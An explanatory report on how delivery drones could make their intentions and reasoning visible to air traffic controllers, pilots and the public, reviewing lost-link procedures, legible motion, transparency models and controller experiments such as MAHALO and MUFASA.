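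If the medical drone's link fails just before it reaches the approach path, continuing to Delft means crossing in front of the landing aircraft, while returning to Rotterdam means turning away from it. To tell which to expect, the controller must know that the link has failed and have the prewritten procedure to hand. Large drones with transponders can signal the failure by transmitting code 7400, which the FAA reserves for a lost link, so the controller knows to consult the procedure. Small delivery drones usually have no transponder.

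For others to predict where a drone will go after it loses its link, the drone also has to follow its lost-link procedure. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault that had stopped the helicopter from carrying out its return procedure, so even a controller who knew the procedure would have looked for the helicopter in the wrong place.

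A more autonomous drone may barely need the link. Its software can fly it on to Delft, choosing its own manoeuvres, so a controller who reads "continue to destination" in the filed procedure learns very little about how the drone will respond to an aircraft on the way.

### Separating aircraft before take-off or in flight

Declared plans help other people only while drones keep to them. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that in 2026 Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter differed over "strategic vs. dynamic deconfliction". Strategic deconfliction removes overlaps at the planning stage, as in the park. In dynamic deconfliction, which others call tactical, aircraft move out of each other's way in flight. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because in the definition from ICAO's operational concept that the University of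 Utah reproduces, "strategic" just means "in advance of tactical", and on a long flight such planning can continue after take-off.

Exchanging planned routes suits delivery companies, which know their routes beforehand and have computers to share them. It is much less suitable for a helicopter pilot following a power line or looking for a missing walker, who often can't say where the helicopter will be in four minutes and would have to reserve a large area to be safe. This pilot needs drones that detect the helicopter and move out of its way.

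Mehrnaz Sabet, who leads a NASA-sponsored project at Cornell University, calls in-flight separation among drones the "missing piece". She points out that drivers don't coordinate their whole journey with every other driver before they leave home. They follow traffic laws and adjust as they go. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* describes a company that is building a "digital air traffic controller" to keep drones apart in flight when traffic becomes denser.

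Planning and in-flight avoidance are probably both necessary, and the FAA's proposal includes some of each, but they have opposite effects on what outsiders know. Planning forces an operator to declare minutes ahead where its drone will be. In-flight avoidance lets drones share the air more efficiently, because nobody has to reserve it for three minutes to make a 30-second crossing, but a drone's declared plan goes out of date each time it swerves. The more drones rely on in-flight avoidance, the more other people need a more current signal of what each one will do next, like the indicators and brake lights on a car.

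### Motion that gives away a goal

A drone can signal its intentions by the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, 2013) defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. It contrasts this with predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and which is usually efficient. The two can conflict. When somebody reaches for the left of two cups, the shortest route is predictable, but swinging out to the left first shows observers the goal sooner.

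Dragan and her colleagues model an observer who expects robots to avoid wasting effort. In a simplified version that uses distance as the measure of effort, the probability of a goal G after part of a journey is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−D / k)

Here D is the detour, which is the distance flown so far plus the shortest remaining distance to G, minus the direct distance from the start to G. The constant k sets how much detour the observer tolerates. A robot's legibility score is the average probability of its true goal during the motion, weighted toward the early part.

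The following numbers are illustrative. A drone can land at site A or site B, both 2,000 m ahead, with A 500 m to the left and B 500 m to the right. The observer thinks they are equally likely, and k is 200 m. The drone is going to A. If it flies straight there, then after 1,000 m of forward progress it is 250 m to the left. The detour is zero for A and 219 m for B, which gives A a probability of

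1 / (1 + exp(−219/200)) ≈ 0.75

If the drone exaggerates its turn and is already 500 m to the left at that stage, the probability of A is 0.89. The exaggerated turn adds only 56 m, or under 3 per cent, to the whole journey.

This takes little extra effort, but it depends on the observer knowing the possible goals. If there is a third site, C, also 2,000 m ahead but 1,500 m to the left, the observer of the direct path gives A a probability of 0.54 at the halfway stage, ahead of C at 0.28. On the exaggerated path, C becomes the most likely goal at 0.50 and A falls to 0.44, so the motion intended to reveal the goal points to the wrong one. Two cups on a table are a fair test of a robot arm, but a drone in open sky can have dozens of plausible destinations, including some that a pilot doesn't know about.

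The experimental evidence comes from tabletop tasks. Dragan and her colleagues showed people videos of a hand, a robot arm or a moving dot heading for one of two targets, and asked them to stop the video when they felt sure of the target. People identified the target sooner when the motion was legible, meaning designed to make the target clear.

### Lights, gestures and augmented reality

In *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers* (2014), Daniel Szafir, Bilge Mutlu and Terrence Fong changed how small drones started, turned and stopped, for example by having them curve and slow down gradually. In the second of two studies, participants felt safer around the modified motion and found it more natural. This is a good reason to use such motion indoors, but people can feel safer near a drone without correctly predicting what it will do.

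A year later, the same researchers measured prediction directly in *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*. They put lights around a drone and asked participants to predict where it would go, with one of four light signals or with none. One signal imitated a car's indicators and another a pair of eyes. Participants predicted faster and more accurately with three of the four signals than without a signal. None of the four was best at everything, since some gave a more precise direction and others were easier to use or would work on more kinds of drone.

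In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (2018), Michael Walker, Hooman Hedayati, Jennifer Lee and Szafir displayed the signal in a headset instead of on the drone. All 60 participants wore headsets and did an assembly task in a space they shared with a drone, which sometimes needed to come to their workstation. One group saw only the real drone. The other four each saw a different virtual addition, such as the drone's next waypoints drawn in the air or a large eye that looked where it was heading. Several of the additions reduced the time people wasted avoiding the drone. The waypoints are the most relevant to aviation because they simply display the planned path, and they improved coordination without giving the reasons for it.

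People also read meaning into movements that nobody has explained to them. In *Aerial Flight Paths for Communication* (2021), Alisha Bevins and Brittany Duncan asked participants what various drone movements meant and how they would respond, first in their own words and then by choosing from categories. Bevins and Duncan recommend that a drone move towards or away from people to make them follow, move across their view to block them, and stay still or change height a lot to make them watch. People below the medical drone may therefore take its hovering as a signal to watch it, even though engineers chose that manoeuvre to keep it clear of a landing aircraft.

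### Whether a pilot could see any of this

In all these experiments, people were near the robot or watched a video of it. If an aircraft flying at 60 m/s and a drone flying at 20 m/s head towards each other, they close the last kilometre in 12.5 seconds. The FAA's guidance for pilots, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance*, allows the same 12.5 seconds for seeing another aircraft, recognising the danger and getting out of the way, which leaves no time to interpret a gesture.

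The drone would also look tiny. At 1 km, a drone 1 m across appears about a ninth as wide as the full moon. Lights on opposite sides of a half-metre ring would be less than 2 arcminutes apart, close to the limit of normal eyesight in ideal conditions, so the pilot would see at most a single dot. The colour or rhythm of the flashes could still carry a message if pilots learned the code. Crewed aircraft already use colour this way, with a red light on the left wing and a green one on the right, but those lights show which way an aircraft is facing, not where its pilot intends to go.

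Lights are visible from further away at night. According to GAO, American rules require small drones flying at night to have a flashing light visible for at least 3 statute miles, which is about a minute away at this closing speed. But a pilot may not pick it out over a city. An army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal's *FAA suspends visual separation between helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft in busy airspace* reports that both aircraft's lights were hard to distinguish from the city's, and that the jet's pilots could barely have seen the helicopter until a collision was unavoidable. In March 2026, after a review found "over-reliance" on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, the FAA told controllers to use radar to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart in busy airspace. Since pilots can miss a helicopter,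 it would be reckless to depend on them to notice a drone's blinking pattern.

Legible motion would be easier to see on a controller's screen than from a cockpit, but it is much slower than a message, which takes a second or two to read. At 20 m/s, the drone flying directly to site A needs about 52 seconds to raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. In the Rotterdam example, the drone and the aircraft come too close after 56 seconds.

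Augmented reality is more promising because it doesn't require anybody to see the drone. A cockpit display could draw the drone's planned path at any distance and in cloud, if the drone's operator transmitted the path and the aircraft could receive it. The FAA has yet to plan that two-way link in detail. Lights and gestures are better suited to people on the ground, who may be standing 20 m from a drone as it lands and have no other source of information.

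### The costs of telling everyone

Even with a perfect data link, operators would have reasons not to share everything. Regular flights from a clinic to the same house reveal something about who lives there, and a message giving the purpose of each flight would reveal more. Remote ID also reveals the operator's location, which helps the police find the operator but equally helps an angry neighbour. American rules limit the loss of privacy by letting a drone transmit a temporary identifier instead of its serial number, and by keeping the owner's name out of the broadcast. In its notice on Part 108, the FAA similarly asks whether position transmitters for crewed aircraft could provide anonymity.

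Security can justify sharing even less. The FAA may allow flights on sensitive government missions to turn off their ADS-B broadcasts, and GAO notes that a 2018 defence act prevents the agency from requiring ADS-B equipment on some military aircraft. For a delivery drone, the more likely worry is theft. A controller needs to know that a drone is low on battery and landing in a park, but the same information could help a thief if the drone is carrying medicines.

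Commercial secrets are harder to protect, because competitors are among the people who need the plans. A company that could see all of a rival's flights could work out where the rival's customers are and how fast the rival is growing. F3548 limits this by giving a supplier the details only of flights near its own, but a supplier with drones all over a city will still learn a great deal.

These arguments apply mainly to broadcasting to everybody, and are much weaker against giving a controller a short reason for a nearby manoeuvre. A message such as "waiting for landing traffic" reveals nothing about the patient, the cargo or the company's sales, and even "low battery" does little harm on a channel that only controllers and nearby pilots can read.

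A subtler problem arises when everybody knows that a drone will always yield. Adam Millard-Ball described the equivalent for driverless cars in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Pedestrians who know that a car will stop can step in front of it, so the car may make very slow progress. In the Rotterdam example, one hover delays the medical drone by 67 seconds. If a rival company or a prankster made it stop ten times, the delivery would be about 11 minutes late and the battery might not last. They would not need a real aircraft if they could fake its ADS-B messages, which carry no proof of who sent them.

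Limiting who can trigger the rule makes more sense than keeping it secret. Anyone could discover a secret rule by flying at the drone a few times, and controllers would lose a useful way to predict what the drone will do. Drones could give way to crewed aircraft and settle conflicts with one another by priority and booking order. They could also check a suspicious ADS-B signal against radar or a camera. If the check is inconclusive, the drone should still stop, because a false alarm delays it by about a minute, while ignoring a real aircraft could endanger the people on board.

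## Which information does each person need?

A drone operator could in principle release everything about a flight, from the battery voltage to every route the software rejected, but a controller with a minute to act could use very little of this, and a resident under the route even less. Researchers have proposed several models of what an autonomous system should disclose. In all of them, people need to know what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next, but the models differ on how much people need to know about how the software works.

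### The three-level model

The best-known model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information an autonomous system should give its operator into three levels. Suppose the medical drone plans to fly east for another 40 seconds, hover until the landing aircraft has passed, and then continue to Delft.

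| Level | Contents | Medical drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Flying to Delft; will stop after 800 m and hover for 27 seconds |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | An aircraft is landing and the drone must stay 2,000 m from it; a detour to the south would use too much battery |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | Will come no closer than about 2,090 m and arrive 27 seconds late, if the pilot lands as planned |

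The model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which each of the three steps depends on the one before. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their levels depend on each other in this way, and they suggest that someone short of time may need only Levels 1 and 3. This suits the controller, who can use the planned hover and the predicted distance to decide whether to intervene, and can leave the battery calculation to someone else.

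Icons can convey Level 2 information without text. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display for a fleet of unmanned vehicles, in which a larger icon means a vehicle can reach the target sooner and a more solid icon means it has better equipment for the task. A supervisor can see at a glance why the software didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

Level 3 is harder to display well, because people misread probabilities. An increase in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, but it cuts failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges instead of single numbers, and graphics where possible. They also advise designers of military displays to give the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, since people take bigger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. That would be bad advice around an airport, because a 99 per cent chance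 of staying separated sounds reassuring but means one breach of the minimum separation in every hundred encounters.

### What a robot should tell people

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, sorts the information by subject instead of by level. Writing for the US Air Force's research office, he lists four things that a robot should convey to the people who work with it:

- **Its purpose**, together with the general rules it follows around people. The medical drone carries samples to a laboratory and gives way to crewed aircraft.
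- **Its task**, including its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. The drone is waiting for a landing aircraft and has 7,200 m left to fly.
- **Its analysis**, meaning how it reaches decisions and from what data. The drone takes the fastest route that keeps the minimum separation, and locates other aircraft from their ADS-B broadcasts.
- **Its environment**, such as weather, hazards and time limits. There is no wind, and the samples must arrive within the hour.

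In Lyons's own example, a rescue robot also hovers over one spot for a long time. If it is checking a victim for signs of life, the hover is normal, but if it is supposed to be returning to base, something has probably gone wrong. A short statement of the robot's current task is enough for a supervisor to tell these cases apart.

The information about analysis helps people recognize when a system may be relying on bad or missing data. Lyons imagines a robot that finds emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. Someone who knows this and learns that an enemy has tampered with the sensors can take manual control of the robot's navigation. Similarly, a supervisor who knows that the medical drone relies on ADS-B will see the danger when a pilot reports by radio that their transmitter has failed, even without understanding the drone's algorithm.

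Lyons thinks a robot should also convey who is responsible for which tasks, and whether the human it works with seems overloaded, tired or upset. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) added a similar two-way element to Chen's model. A clear division of tasks would be valuable in shared airspace, where it isn't obvious who must keep the drone and the aircraft apart. Monitoring people's state is harder to justify. Lyons suggests that a robot might take on more of the work when its human partner is overloaded, but a controller isn't the drone's partner and would not want the drone to change its behaviour at the busiest time.

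Lyons points out that people can learn a robot's purpose and methods in training, which leaves the display free for information that changes. A drone supervisor can learn once that the software favours the fastest route and doesn't need a reminder every time the drone hovers. However, the pilot of a passing aircraft and the people below will have had no training on this drone. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) add in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* that designers, testers and users need different evidence to judge whether a system deserves their trust.

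### From the chosen path to the search behind it

Zou and Borst wanted to combine user-centred models like Chen's, explainable AI and ecological interface design, which displays the physical limits on both people and machines, in a single scheme. Their taxonomy has three parts. Operational transparency covers what the system is doing and what will follow from it. Engineering transparency covers how the software found its answer. Domain transparency connects the two by showing the limits within which any answer must fall.

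The taxonomy divides these parts into seven categories. Filling them in for the medical drone requires a few more illustrative numbers. Delft is 8,000 m to the east. The drone can fly 10,000 m without using its battery reserve, and hovering uses as much power as flying. The planning software evaluates stopping the drone at points 400 m apart along the route, or flying it around the south of the airport.

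| Part | Category | Medical drone |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Solution | Fly 800 m, hover for 27 seconds, continue to Delft |
| Operational | Purpose | Reach Delft as fast as possible and stay 2,000 m from crewed aircraft |
| Operational | Expected outcomes | Old path: 1,580 m from the aircraft after 75 seconds. New path: 2,090 m after 78 seconds |
| Domain | Domain constraints | Minimum separation, battery range, permitted area, wind |
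| Engineering | Explored solutions | Stops after 0, 400, 800 and 1,200 m; detour to the south |
| Engineering | Cost values | Journey times of 467, 447 and 427 seconds for the first three stops, and 566 seconds for the detour |
| Engineering | Computational process | The order in which the software tried and rejected these options |

The software chooses to stop the drone after 800 m because that gives the shortest permitted journey. If the drone flew 1,200 m before stopping, the aircraft would pass only 1,800 m away. The detour would keep the drone clear of the aircraft but exceed the battery limit.

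A display could show the battery limit as a percentage, but Zou and Borst prefer to draw the area that the drone can still use. The drone can visit a point only if

distance from the drone to the point + distance from the point to Delft ≤ 10,000 m

The points that satisfy this fill an ellipse, with the drone at one focus and Delft at the other. Halfway to Delft, the ellipse extends √(5000² − 4000²) = 3,000 m to each side of the direct route. The detour passes 4,000 m south of the halfway point and is about 11,300 m long, so it leaves the ellipse. On a map, a supervisor can see why the software rejected the detour and which others would work, without reading an explanation.

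The battery limit also determines how long the drone can wait. The chosen plan uses the equivalent of 8,533 m of range, which leaves enough battery for another 73 seconds of hovering. If the pilot abandons the landing, or a second aircraft follows, the remaining hover time may be more useful to the controller than the reason for the hover.

The engineering categories fit a program that searches through possible routes, but a neural network trained to fly a drone may not keep a list of rejected routes. For such systems, Zou and Borst suggest disclosing the training data, the training method and the trained model instead, but they have not yet tested this approach.

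### What controllers and drone experts wanted

Zou and Borst turned the seven categories into 20 pieces of information and asked 24 people from Europe and China how useful each would be. Twelve were licensed air traffic controllers, including one who was also a drone expert. The other 12 were drone pilots, engineers or other drone experts. All 24 answered an online questionnaire as if they were supervising drone traffic near Rotterdam's airport, with no power to direct crewed aircraft.

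The questionnaire described three situations. In the simple one, a medical drone flying from Rotterdam to Delft conflicted with a landing aircraft, and the software proposed a new path. In the failure situation, the software could not find a path. In the complex one, several drones with different missions needed to cross the approach path. Participants rated each item from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful", first from a written description and later, for the simple and complex situations, from pictures of a possible display.

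Both groups considered all 20 items to have some value but clearly preferred operational to engineering information. The statistical test ranked the members of each group by how far their two average ratings differed, then added up the ranks for each preference. Operational information received 74 of the 78 points among the controllers and 63 of the 66 among the drone experts. This implies that only one or two people in each group preferred engineering information. One controller wanted to know why the software had chosen a route and what its disadvantages were, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful."

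This is weaker evidence about reasons than it may appear, because eight of the 20 items were predictions of where, when and how closely aircraft would pass, and only one was the system's purpose. A high average for operational information therefore mostly shows that people wanted to know about separation. The four domain items counted towards both averages, which probably made the gap between them look smaller.

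Controllers particularly wanted to see where separation would be lost, and how that location would change if the drone took the new path. They found the probability of losing separation less useful, though some drone experts liked it. One controller wrote that "ATC does not control considering probability," and another said that when controllers see a gap that is too small, the priority is to increase it. People in both groups saw little value in predictions for the old path. Wind was the least popular of the domain items, probably because a supervisor can't tell from a wind speed what will happen to the drone.

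Opinions also depended on the situation. The controllers rated engineering information significantly higher in the failure scenario than in the complex one, but their ratings did not differ significantly between the failure and simple scenarios. The drone experts' ratings of the written descriptions did not differ significantly between any scenarios. Zou and Borst conclude that people want to see more of the software's workings when it fails. Several participants said this in their comments, and it is plausible, but the ratings only partly support it.

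In the complex situation, people tended to want less information because they feared overload. But more drones also mean more potential conflicts, so the supervisor may need more help just when they want less on the screen. Zou and Borst think part of the solution is to train supervisors to find the relevant information quickly.

### How participants grouped the information

The questionnaire also asked people to group items they thought belonged together. Zou and Borst counted how often participants grouped each pair of items, and used an algorithm to find clusters of strongly linked items. Controllers and drone experts produced nearly the same three clusters: expected outcomes, the solution with its limits, and the internal process. The only difference was that drone experts put the minimum separation with the limits, while controllers, for whom it is the standard any outcome has to meet,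 put it with the outcomes.

Zou and Borst say that this validates the structure of their taxonomy. Participants separated the internal process from nearly everything else without being told about operational or engineering transparency. But the domain items did not form their own cluster, and the system's goals clustered with the internal process, although the taxonomy classes goals as operational. Zou and Borst explain the goals' placement by saying that a program's cost values should follow from its goals. The result still suggests that designers shouldn't assume people see "why did it do this?" and "how does it work?" as separate questions.

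Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two professions' ratings, but with only twelve people in each group, the tests could easily have missed a real one. Based on the first part of the survey, Zou and Borst suggested in *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems* that a "one-size-fits-all" design might be possible. But after seeing the pictures, controllers thought the information would be more useful in complex traffic than they had expected, while drone experts thought it would be less useful.

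### Preferences and performance

These people rated descriptions and pictures without having to keep a drone away from an aircraft, and their preferences might change after an hour of supervising simulated traffic. More than half thought the additional workload would not be very high, but they never had to read the information while doing the job.

Information that people would rather not have may still help them catch a mistake. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that used Chen's three levels. When the display added reasoning to basic information, participants' correct use of the software's advice rose by 11 per cent, and their correct rejection of bad advice rose by 12 per cent. Adding uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2 per cent but correct rejection by another 14 per cent. The task was planning missions for unmanned vehicles, so the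 figures don't prove that the controllers were wrong about probabilities.

### When the software fails

Zou and Borst are only half right to criticise the three-level model for not explicitly including how a system makes its decisions. Chen and colleagues put the "reasoning process" in Level 2, and Level 1 can include basic details of how the system plans. However, their examples of Level 2 are mostly constraints and trade-offs, such as fuel limits or the reason for choosing one vehicle over another. The examples cover much less of the computation that turned these into a plan.

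The omission hardly matters while the medical drone is hovering as expected. Suppose instead that two temporary closures leave a gap 300 m wide on the way to Delft, and the software reports that no path exists. The battery is nearly full, there is no wind, and the supervisor can see the gap on the map. The constraints don't explain the failure, but a picture of the explored routes can show that the software only considers points 400 m apart and that none of them lies in the gap. The supervisor can then steer the drone through by hand, or leave it where it is and ask an engineer to use a finer grid.

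Zou and Borst suggest working through a failure in roughly this order, from the original conflict to the constraints and only then to the search. Many failures will have an ordinary cause, like a strong headwind, and the supervisor can stop as soon as they find it. (Software can display a search as a still picture or an animation, and an animation takes longer to watch.)

Researchers on TAPAS, a European project on AI for air traffic control, argue that controllers may not need to know how a system works if they have good operational information. Experienced controllers judge a proposed solution by whether it will keep aircraft apart, and they may trust the system if they can check this. Zou and Borst accept the argument for normal operations but think engineering information becomes important when the system behaves in ways people don't expect.

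That is a sensible compromise, but it depends on people noticing the failure. A predicted separation of 2,090 m comes from the same system that chose the path. If that system has the wrong position for the aircraft, the prediction will also be wrong but will look normal. So will the search, because the software searched correctly with bad data.

None of the seven categories covers the traffic data that the software used. Zou and Borst can leave this out because they assume that the system has complete knowledge of the controlled airspace. Lyons includes data sources, and the National Academies cite researchers who recommend showing which parts of the situation a system has taken into account. For a drone supervisor, a simple marker on each aircraft that the planner has included could be more useful than a picture of the planner's search, because a missing marker would immediately warn the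 supervisor that an aircraft had been left out.

### Always visible or on demand

Zou and Borst's participants disagreed about when information should appear. Controllers generally preferred to call it up by clicking on an aircraft or moving the pointer over it, as they do on a radar screen. Drone experts tended to prefer switching it on for the whole display or having the software show it automatically. At least four of the twelve controllers never wanted to see the software's inner workings. Controllers in ARTIMATION, another European project, also wanted explanations hidden by default but accessible.

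Showing information only on request keeps the screen clear, but it only helps people who know to ask. The controller at Überlingen had no reason to check whether the Boeing was descending, so he probably would not have looked even if the information had been one click away.

Automatic display solves this problem when the software can recognise that something is wrong. The software can easily detect that it has found no path, but it can't warn about an aircraft missing from its data. The display therefore needs to show at all times where the drone is, where it is going next, and which traffic its software has detected. A short reason can appear when the drone departs from its plan or from a rule, and the supervisor can open the remaining details.

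Researchers disagree about how much people can take in during an operation. According to the National Academies, some expect people to need more live information about AI systems that learn, because what they learned in training will go out of date. Others think that people in fast, demanding work will be too busy to evaluate the system, so they must learn about it beforehand or review it afterwards. The National Academies regard the choice between continuous, sequential and on-demand information as an open research question.

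### A controller, a supervisor and a resident

The controller with a landing aircraft and 56 seconds to act would get most of what matters from the message "holding 2.2 km west of approach, can wait 73 seconds more." It gives the next action and its limit, and a map can show the rest. The controller needs a reason only when the drone departs from the rules. Zou and Borst's survey is only indirect evidence for this job because its controllers were imagining themselves supervising the drones.

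A supervisor whose software has failed first needs to know what the drone will do if nobody intervenes and how long its battery will last. Finding the cause can wait until the drone is safe. The supervisor also needs a way to act, because even a perfect explanation of the failure is of little use to someone who can't steer the drones or close airspace. In the survey, more than half of each group, controllers and drone experts, ranked direct control of the drones as their first choice. In more complex traffic, controllers leaned towards closing areas of airspace to protect crewed aircraft, while drone experts preferred to steer the drones themselves.

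Neither the survey nor the three-level model was designed for members of the public. (IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on transparency, does treat them as a separate audience, alongside groups such as accident investigators.) Lyons comes closest to addressing their needs when he suggests that people should know what a robot is for and how it will treat them. Somebody in Delft who sees the medical drone overhead might want to know who operates it, whether it is filming, and where to complain about the noise. The operator can publish this before the first flight. If the drone has to land in a park, however, the people there need to know immediately that it is coming down and that they should move away, while details about its battery can wait.

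## Do air traffic controllers work better with a machine that shows its reasons?

Zou and Borst only asked controllers what they would like to know. In other experiments, controllers received advice from a machine, saw varying amounts of its reasoning, and then had to act. The traffic was mostly airliners at cruising height, where aircraft must usually stay 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The machine usually proposed a manoeuvre and left the decision to the controller, so the results are a better guide to how controllers would treat advice from a drone traffic manager than to how they would treat a drone that acts by itself.

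The largest of these experiments was part of MAHALO, a European project that reported its results in 2022. It compared the effects of transparency with those of conformance, which is how closely a system's solution matches the one its human user would have chosen. A proposal that matches what the controller was about to do needs little explanation. But a machine that only imitates people can't improve on them, so there is also a case for letting it look for better solutions and show its reasons. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) nicknamed the combinations of transparency and conformance, using "peculiar AI" for a system that does strange things for reasons the controller understands and "confusing AI" for one that does the right thing for reasons the controller can't see.

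### The solution space diagram

MAHALO's main tool for showing reasons was the solution space diagram, which researchers at Delft University of Technology have been developing. It appears as a ring around the aircraft the controller has selected. Each point's direction from the centre gives a heading, and its distance from the centre gives a speed. Red zones mark the combinations of heading and speed that would cause a conflict with another aircraft.

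The Rotterdam example can show where the red zones come from. The landing aircraft is 5,000 m from the drone, in a direction 36.9° east of north. Subtracting the aircraft's velocity from the drone's gives the drone's velocity relative to the aircraft. The two will pass less than 2,000 m apart if this relative velocity points within an angle α of the aircraft, where

sin α = minimum separation / current distance = 2000 / 5000 = 0.4

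This makes α about 23.6°, so the dangerous directions run from 13.3° to 60.5° east of north. The drone flies east at 20 m/s and the aircraft flies south at 60 m/s. Relative to the aircraft, the drone moves east at 20 m/s and north at 60 m/s. That direction is 18.4° east of north, which is inside the dangerous range. If the drone hovers, its relative velocity points due north, which is outside the range, so there is no conflict.

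Repeating this for every heading and speed fills in the diagram. At 20 m/s, all headings from about 57° to 150° are red, but due east is free at 14 m/s or less. A supervisor could see from the diagram that the drone could slow down instead of stopping.

The diagram shows which manoeuvres would work, but not why the program chose one of them over the others. In Zou and Borst's taxonomy, this is domain transparency, and it leaves the controller free to find a different solution.

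### Thirty-two controllers and nine kinds of advice

Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden for *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They discarded faulty data from two people, which left 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. In the first session, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers had repeated six traffic situations six times each, rotating the map to disguise the repetition. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a program that handled the routine work and proposed a new heading for one aircraft whenever it found a conflict. They could accept the proposed heading, adjust it or change the aircraft's altitude instead. The Swedish group could also reject the proposal and move the other aircraft.

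The advisories had three levels of conformance to controllers' habits. A personal model based them on what each controller had tended to do in the first session, and a group model based them on what the controllers had tended to do collectively. An optimised model didn't use these habits and was designed to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible.

Controllers saw each kind of advisory at three levels of detail. The lowest showed a line for the new heading. The next added the solution space diagram, and the highest also added a short text that included the target separation, the distance the advisory was meant to keep between aircraft. Every controller tried all nine combinations in two traffic situations. After each decision, the simulation paused while the controller rated the advisory.

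Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond more favourably when they had more information. But transparency had no significant main effect: averaged over the three kinds of advisory, more information made no reliable difference to the controllers' agreement, workload or speed, or to how far they changed the target separation. If anything, the trend was negative. (For acceptance, the statistical test compared all nine combinations at once, so it could not isolate the effect of transparency.)

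The researchers' explanation is that the extra information made it easier for controllers to see that they disagreed with an advisory. Suppose an advisory aims to keep two aircraft 6.6 nautical miles apart, as one of the optimised advisories in Italy did, and the controller usually leaves 9. The turn may look acceptable when shown only as a line on the radar screen, but if the text gives the target as 6.6, the controller can see that it is smaller than usual and may turn the aircraft a little further.

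Westin and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the first session's data. They split each national group in half by how close each controller's usual separation was to the optimised model's target. As the display showed more, controllers near the target tended to respond to the optimised advisories as well as before or better, while the others tended to respond worse. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the median controller near the target left the separation unchanged, while the median controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

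This is plausible but not conclusive. The researchers noticed the split in preferences in their data and explored it with groups of only seven or nine people. They compared seven measures at three levels of transparency, in two scenarios at each of two sites, which makes 84 comparisons. About four would be significant by chance, but eleven were. Ten of those favoured the controllers whose preferred separation was near the target, so preferred separation probably mattered. It's less certain that transparency exposed the disagreement. Six of the eleven differences appeared with the full explanation, as expected, but four appeared with the plain line, when the display did not give the target.

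Transparency and conformance interacted significantly only in the agreement ratings for the second Italian scenario. As the display showed more information, controllers agreed more with the group advisories and less with both the optimised and the personal ones. It is hard to see why controllers would object more to their own preferred solution once they saw it clearly. The interaction may also be due to chance. With four such measures in each scenario at each site, at least one result this strong (p = 0.011) would appear by chance in about one experiment in six, if the tests were independent.

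### Why the personal advice was not very personal

Conformance had clearer effects than transparency, but the effects differed between scenarios. In the second Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with the personal and group advisories than with the optimised ones. In the first Italian scenario, controllers there preferred the optimised advisories and changed the target separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal ones. When they saw only the line, they rated the optimised advisory as closer to their own way of working than the personal advisory, which was designed to imitate them.

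The personal models were weak. Six solutions to each situation were too few to train a machine-learning model for each controller, so the researchers built the models by hand from whatever patterns they could find. Most controllers were not very consistent. When the same conflict recurred, they moved different aircraft, turned them in different directions or left different gaps.

The optimised model's advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the run and aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles. In Sweden it came at least 96 seconds into the run and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles. Most of the personal models gave their advice earlier than that, so many of the Swedish controllers may already have had another solution in mind. Their less favourable response could have been due to the wider separation, the later advice or both.

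Cocchioni and colleagues conclude, surprisingly given these results, that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing, but a controller needs some information to check whether it is. Their suggestion to concentrate explanations on cases where the controller and the system disagree is better. However, the system would have to predict what the controller prefers to offer an explanation at the right moment, and MAHALO's personal models could not do this reliably. It would be simpler to let controllers request an explanation with a button marked "why?".

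An advisory can also add work. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary of MAHALO on the European Commission's research website, notes that controllers who receive an advisory must work out their own solution and also compare it with the advisory. For example, MAHALO's advisories always moved one aircraft, while some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. An explanation of the program's choice would not remove this difference and would take extra time to read.

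### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided having to model controllers by replaying what they had done. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment. Sixteen experienced controllers each solved the same conflict four times without realising it was the same one. In a later session, they faced it again with advisories they believed came from automation. Some advisories were recordings of the controller's own solution, and others were a colleague's solution, which was safe but different.

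Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. This is better evidence for conformance than anything in MAHALO, because the advisories really were personal. But controllers still rejected 61 of 256 of their own solutions, or 24 per cent, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page on the follow-up project.

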